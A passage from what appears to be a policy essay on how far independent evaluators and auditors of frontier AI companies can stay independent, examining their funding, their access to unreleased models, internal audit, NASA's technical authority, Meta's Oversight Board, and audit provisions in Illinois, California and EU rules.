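METR, which relies on donations, did not take payment from OpenAI for the July investigation. Its standard policy rules out such fees but allows free use of a company's models. The team used about $400,000 worth of free model credits over the six days. These credits don't pay anyone's salary, so losing them would not force METR to close. But METR would have needed a generous donor to do the same analysis at full price.

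Evaluators that refuse fees must also find money elsewhere. Apollo Research (2024) reported in December that it was still seeking long-term, seven-figure commitments from philanthropists, and that its leaders spent a lot of their time on fundraising. This leaves them less time for testing models. Donors can also stop giving, and a donor who owned shares in an AI company would have their own financial interest.

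It is not clear whether OpenAI is paying Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire for the November assessments, or how much. If OpenAI is paying them, DeAngelo's argument about auditors applies to them too. A fixed fee that doesn't depend on the findings would help, but the evaluators would still hope to have their contracts renewed.

An outside evaluator may have more at stake than its fee, because the company it examines might want to buy it. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The possibility of a sale gives an evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the company, whatever it charges for its work. Goodfire's refusal counts in its favour, but a rule against fees would not remove this kind of pressure.

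People also move between AI companies and outside evaluators. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI, and Balesni worked at Apollo before he joined OpenAI. Khlaaf left OpenAI in 2021 and now criticises the industry. Former employees know where to look, which makes them better evaluators. An evaluator who hopes a company will hire her might be gentler with it, though nobody seems to have measured whether this happens. Few people can do this work, so a ban on such moves could leave the evaluators short of staff.

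### Dependence on access

An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access. Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body, so it doesn't need OpenAI's fees, but it could not properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards before the release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that it had solved an earlier problem. More public money would not have helped unless the institute also got a working copy of the final version in time.

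METR has the same difficulty. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement before the model's release in June 2026. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post about the results. Legal approval might be necessary to protect secrets, but it is harder to see why communications staff should have to approve an independent evaluator's post.

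The best evidence that the need for access affects evaluators' judgement is a footnote in the July investigation. Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their substantive conclusions.

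Suppose a blunt report would lower METR's chance of being called in by the next company from 60% to 40%. METR charges nothing, so it would lose no income, but it would be less likely to get to investigate an incident that the public might otherwise never understand. A conscientious evaluator might soften a sentence for that reason, and might even be right to do so, but readers couldn't tell which sentence had been softened.

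Having many clients may not protect an AI evaluator from this pressure the way it protects an auditor. An auditor's other clients would leave after a cover-up because investors want strict audits. METR has worked with all the largest American developers, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also lists reviews of companies' own risk assessments, including one by Anthropic. But if no investor or regulator insists on strict AI evaluations, a damaging report might alarm METR's other clients more than a lenient one.

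The Gujarat trial is a limited guide for AI companies, because a court had already ordered the plants there to submit to audits. An AI company under no such order could let a central fund pay METR's full costs and still decide which training run METR could see.

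## Which arrangements protect a reviewer's authority and budget?

Management can get around a reviewer by controlling the reviewer's money, time, scope or access. Organisations and lawmakers have tried several ways to protect reviewers, but each blocks only some of these routes.

### Internal audit at an AI company

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should set up internal audit teams that report to the board. Directors work part-time and learn about risks mainly from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Under his proposal, a chief risk officer would tell the board how dangerous a model is, and the head of internal audit would tell it how far to trust that report.

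The auditors would ask how staff chose which dangerous capabilities to test for, challenge generous readings of the results and check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Schuett thought this necessary partly because the people who test a model during training often built it. A pause also costs so much that everyone involved has a reason to judge the safeguards adequate.

The board's control over the audit team's budget and who leads it would protect the team here too. The auditors also draw up their own work plan for the board to approve, which makes it harder to steer them away from a weak area. But they don't control the launch date, so they might tell the board in March that January's tests were rushed, when customers have already had the model for weeks.

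Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls, less fraud and better financial performance. Well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, which could explain these associations, and none of the studies covered a leading AI developer.

He also names three limits. The first is that audits can slow a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thought auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have added weeks or months. He argued that such delays can also benefit the company, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example slightly overstates the case for internal audit, because a team that checks risk management might not have caught a wrong answer in a demo.

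Executives can also capture the auditors informally. A head of audit who hopes to become finance director has a reason to please the chief executive, even if only the board can dismiss her. Schuett therefore wanted outside auditors as well. Few candidates know both auditing and AI, so he suggested that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing.

### What the auditors examine, and how often

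*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the practical choices, the most important of which is what to audit.

| Subject of the audit | Typical question | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the tests for dangerous capabilities work? | Quickly | High |
| The systems around it | Would monitoring detect misuse, and could a thief copy the model? | More slowly | Medium |
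| Governance | Did the right people decide, with the right information? | Slowest | Low |

An executive who wants a quiet audit has an obvious reason to choose a governance audit, which is the cheapest and least disruptive kind. It is also the easiest to pass without being safe. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit bureau that had risk registers and written incident procedures but left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, and suffered a huge data breach in 2017. They think auditors should combine all three subjects, although this costs the most.

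Timing is a problem for any annual audit. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a company might release three models between audits. They suggest annual audits for governance and other things that change slowly, with extra reviews after an incident. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to half the time between releases. Automated checks could run continuously, but someone has to build them and check that they work.

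Gomez and colleagues prefer a head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. An in-house team can read secret material safely, but outsiders may doubt that it judges its own company impartially. An outside firm looks more independent until it starts selling the company other services. The company may also not want to show an outside firm much. A company can change its arrangement later, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from a fully outsourced audit in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024.

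Professional standards give internal auditors unrestricted access to information. At an AI company, that could include the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief could use the weights to run a copy of the model, so Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms and timed, monitored sessions. If the company still refuses access to logs, incident records or staff, the auditors can confirm that a policy exists but not that anyone follows it. They should then tell the board that they can give only limited assurance, so that the refusal appears in the report.

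### NASA's technical authority

Internal auditors can't stop a launch. After a fatal accident, investigators proposed that NASA should have engineers who could, with money of their own.

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. In August the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the shuttle programme had been under pressure to meet a February 2004 deadline for the space station, and that its safety staff depended on the programme for funding.

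The board called for a technical authority outside the programme. It would set technical standards, have the sole right to waive them and verify independently that a shuttle was ready to fly. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. On paper, this blocked more routes for pressure than internal audit does, because the programme couldn't cut the authority's budget and its engineers had no deadline of their own to meet.

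NASA set up an authority under its chief engineer to check projects, then reorganised it in 2006. It now works through engineering, safety and medical staff at NASA's centres, who aren't funded by the projects they check. Disputes between these staff and a project can go as far as NASA's administrator.

The first hard case came in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the chief safety officer both recorded that the shuttle Discovery was not ready to fly because foam might still come off part of the tank. Griffin overruled them, and Discovery flew safely in July. The two officials accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Nobody had cut their budgets or hidden their objection. Separate funding meant that Griffin heard a clear "no" and had to answer for overruling it, but he still made the final decision.

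The shuttle's later record can't show whether the reform made it safer. It flew 22 more times without losing a crew, but even at the earlier rate of two shuttles lost in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three.

### The trust that pays for Meta's Oversight Board

NASA's engineers still worked for NASA, but Meta, then called Facebook, tried to put more distance between itself and a reviewer. In 2019 it committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust that pays for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. Under the board's charter, the trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how she decided a case.

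*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) recommends that AI companies set up similar bodies with irrevocable funding, whose members serve fixed, staggered terms and can be removed only for cause. It also recommends that the company reply publicly to every recommendation. Yoshino and Lemos are members of the Oversight Board, so they are partly defending their own institution, though they admit it is far from perfect.

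Meta's Oversight Board reports that it has issued more than 200 binding decisions on whether Meta keeps a post up. It also reports making more than 300 recommendations, about 75% of which Meta has adopted at least in part. The adoption rate doesn't show how much the board has changed Meta's behaviour, because a board that only recommended things Meta was likely to accept would also have a high rate.

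A trust protects a reviewer only while the trust has money. If a board costs $40 million a year (an invented figure), $130 million lasts a little over three years, and the company regains some influence as the renewal approaches. Meta added $150 million in 2022. To pay $40 million a year indefinitely from a 4% return, a trust would need to start with $1 billion, which a leading AI company could afford but might not want to give away.

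The trust also doesn't control what reaches the board. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The board later complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. A trust would protect AI reviewers less than it protects the board, because it could pay for staff and perhaps computing power but couldn't give them access to an unreleased model.

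### Taking the choice of evaluator away from the client

In the earlier example, the evaluator with a $2 million contract lost no money by being candid once the client no longer controlled renewal. Under an arrangement that removes this control, companies would pay into a common pool, an independent body would assign evaluators at random, and each evaluator would serve a fixed term that the company couldn't cut short.

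The best evidence on how to protect reviewers comes from a trial in Gujarat, where assigning auditors to clients, paying them centrally and re-checking their work together cut false reports by about 80%. Fixed terms seem weak by themselves. Gujarat's old three-year limit on auditors' terms didn't make their reports reliable, probably because an auditor's next client could also choose someone more lenient.

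Such schemes are hard to pass into law. In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign rating agencies to certain complex securities, so that issuers could no longer pick the agency. Congress replaced the plan with a study in the final act, and issuers still choose who rates their securities.

Some parts of such an arrangement already exist for AI, but in separate states. Illinois can recover the cost of running its new AI safety act from the largest developers, each paying a proportionate share (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California is about to create official lists of AI auditors. A state could combine the two by collecting audit fees the same way and choosing auditors from its list, but neither state has decided to do this.

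Random assignment would work badly with very few evaluators. Suppose four organisations are able to audit a large developer, and two of them already do other work for it. The draw is then between the remaining two, and the developer could offer both of them future contracts. The body that assigns evaluators could also come under pressure, especially if the companies it serves help choose its leaders.

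### Who hires the auditor under the new laws

Lawmakers have mostly left the choice of auditor with the company. California's and New York's existing laws on the most advanced AI models require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to commission an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Illinois will require an audit. The table compares the Illinois act with five other sets of rules.

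| Rules | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the auditor | What must be published | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | The developer; the audit provision sets no limits | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | Audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 (voluntary) | The company, which can pick one the state has designated | The company, at market rates and whatever the result | The company; the state can also suspend or end a designation | The state's criteria, but not the audits | January 2027; criteria due by January 2028 |
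| California AB 1405 | Apparently the company, from registered auditors | Apparently the company | Apparently the company; the state can also strike an auditor off | Details of registered auditors; the audit report goes to the company | January 2029 |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The company | The company | The company | Summaries of its framework and risk reports, where needed | August 2025 |
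| EU AI Act, Article 26 | No auditor; the deployer appoints people to oversee the system | The deployer | The deployer | No general duty to publish findings | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Apparently the company | Apparently the company | Apparently the company | Unclear | Signed in September 2026 |

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers that build the largest models and have revenue above $500 million a year to hire an independent third party to audit them every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of these models.

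These rules stop a company from tying the auditor's pay to a clean report, but they don't stop it from hiring someone else the following year. In the $2 million example, an auditor who reported candidly would still lose $0.8 million. A court could treat the hope of renewal as a financial interest, but then almost no paid auditor would qualify, and the act expressly allows auditors to be paid.

The auditor is entitled to see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read the material on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. METR's researchers needed three visits to OpenAI under similar conditions, but the act sets no minimum time.

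The audit report must describe the auditor's methods, the kind of information it examined and any conflicts of interest. It must also assess whether the company has given senior staff the power to make its safety rules work, so an auditor could report that a safety team has a veto but isn't allowed to use it. The company can redact the public version to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify what it removed. Illinois officials also receive a redacted copy, and it is unclear whether they can demand the full report, because one provision gives them access "with redactions" while another refers to unredacted reports in their possession.

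Under the act's text, the audit covers only the section on safety frameworks and related reports, not the separate duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as a check on compliance with the act's obligations.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to commission the audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. Even the smallest company covered takes in about $1.4 million a day. A company that wanted to avoid an audit could afford the fine, though the publicity might deter it more.

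### California's lists of auditors

California's SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) has a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess AI risks. The agency must decide how to suspend or remove an organisation that has a conflict of interest, misstates something in a report or fails to keep proper records. No one is required to hire these organisations, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney) presents the framework as voluntary and flexible.

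A company might want an audit anyway, because it counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm the system caused. But a company that expects lawsuits will want a favourable report more than a thorough one. Its competitors and other AI companies will also influence the standards, since the working groups that advise the agency must include engineers from rival firms.

The companion act, AB 1405, has stricter rules about who can do the work. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, although the digest mentions no waiting period afterwards. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

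This gives auditors a reason to report faults even when that would upset a client. If the state struck an auditor off for concealing a fault, the auditor would lose all its covered work in California, even if its other clients didn't mind the cover-up. But the threat depends on a state agency noticing a single lenient audit and acting on it, and the agency would need its own staff and money to do that.

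### The European rules and the White House Accord

The EU's code of practice asks signatories for the internal assurance that Schuett and Gomez and colleagues discuss, with results that go to the board, and for testing by qualified outside evaluators. A company can skip the outside tests if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for evaluators early and couldn't find any. The second exception is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to make the work attractive to evaluators.

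Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor each system and suspend its use if it appears to pose a serious risk to people's health, safety or rights.

This is one of the few rules that give an organisation a duty to stop. But the deployer picks the overseers, pays them and can move them to another job. If a hospital authorises a nurse to switch off a triage system but gives her only half an hour a week to watch it, she has little more than formal authority. An inspector could argue that half an hour isn't adequate support, though probably only after something had gone wrong. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

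The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 includes several of the same protections. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. He called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. OpenAI counts its restricted agreements with outside assessors towards meeting the accord. It is unclear how much access the accord requires.

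### Cost and delay

The largest developers can afford audits. A $3 million audit would take 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois covers, and a far smaller share from the biggest. Cost is a much stronger objection for an independent hospital, which has to pay for a whole test itself. A pooled fund could pay for one test of a widely used model on several hospitals' records. This would reduce the cost to each hospital and take the choice of tester away from its department heads.

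How much a review delays releases depends on whether the reviewer can block them. The Illinois audit happens once a year and doesn't hold up a release, so it should take little of developers' time, but it also can't keep a dangerous model off the market. A technical authority like the one the Columbia board proposed could, though it would sometimes delay a product that turned out to be safe. Such a delay does harm, particularly if the product would have helped patients or protected computers from attack, and nobody has good figures for comparing that harm with the harm a delay might prevent.

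### Too few auditors

At a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors. She warned that a register without them would lead to poor audits and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses depend on.

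Financial audits show that companies can operate under outside checks, but accountants had agreed rules to apply. An AI auditor in 2028 may have to decide for itself whether a company's test of an AI system's bioweapons knowledge is adequate.

Auditors whose independence is well protected can still lack the staff to finish on time, as happened in English local government. A central body, Public Sector Audit Appointments, chooses the auditors for nearly all councils and sets the auditors' fees, so a council can't choose a lenient one. It reported that by the September 2023 deadline, auditors had given opinions on the latest accounts of only five of 467 local bodies. Audit firms had too few qualified staff for increasingly complicated work.

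California and Illinois have until 2028 or 2029, which leaves time to train auditors if someone pays for the training. The Illinois rule on competence also allows an ordinary audit firm to bring in AI specialists, so more firms could qualify. But many of those specialists now work for the developers, which can usually pay them more.

### False reassurance from a weak audit

A bad audit can do more harm than no audit if people rely on it, as the Australian ombudsman's mistaken endorsement of Robodebt showed.

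The Illinois audit carries a similar risk because it checks whether a company has followed a framework that the company wrote. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that can design a new virus without human help. A model that can guide a trained biologist through most of the work would fall below that threshold. The auditor could truthfully report full compliance, and a reader might conclude that the model was safe. The act requires the framework to cover certain subjects, such as how the company secures its models, but lets the company set the thresholds.

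Publishing the auditor's methods will help readers who know what to look for. Regular re-checks like those in Gujarat would help more. The EU's AI Office can run its own evaluation of a model, which comes closest to this. Neither Illinois's audit provision nor SB 813 includes a routine re-check. The digest of AB 1405 describes investigations of alleged violations, so the state might look into a weak audit only after someone outside had noticed the problem.
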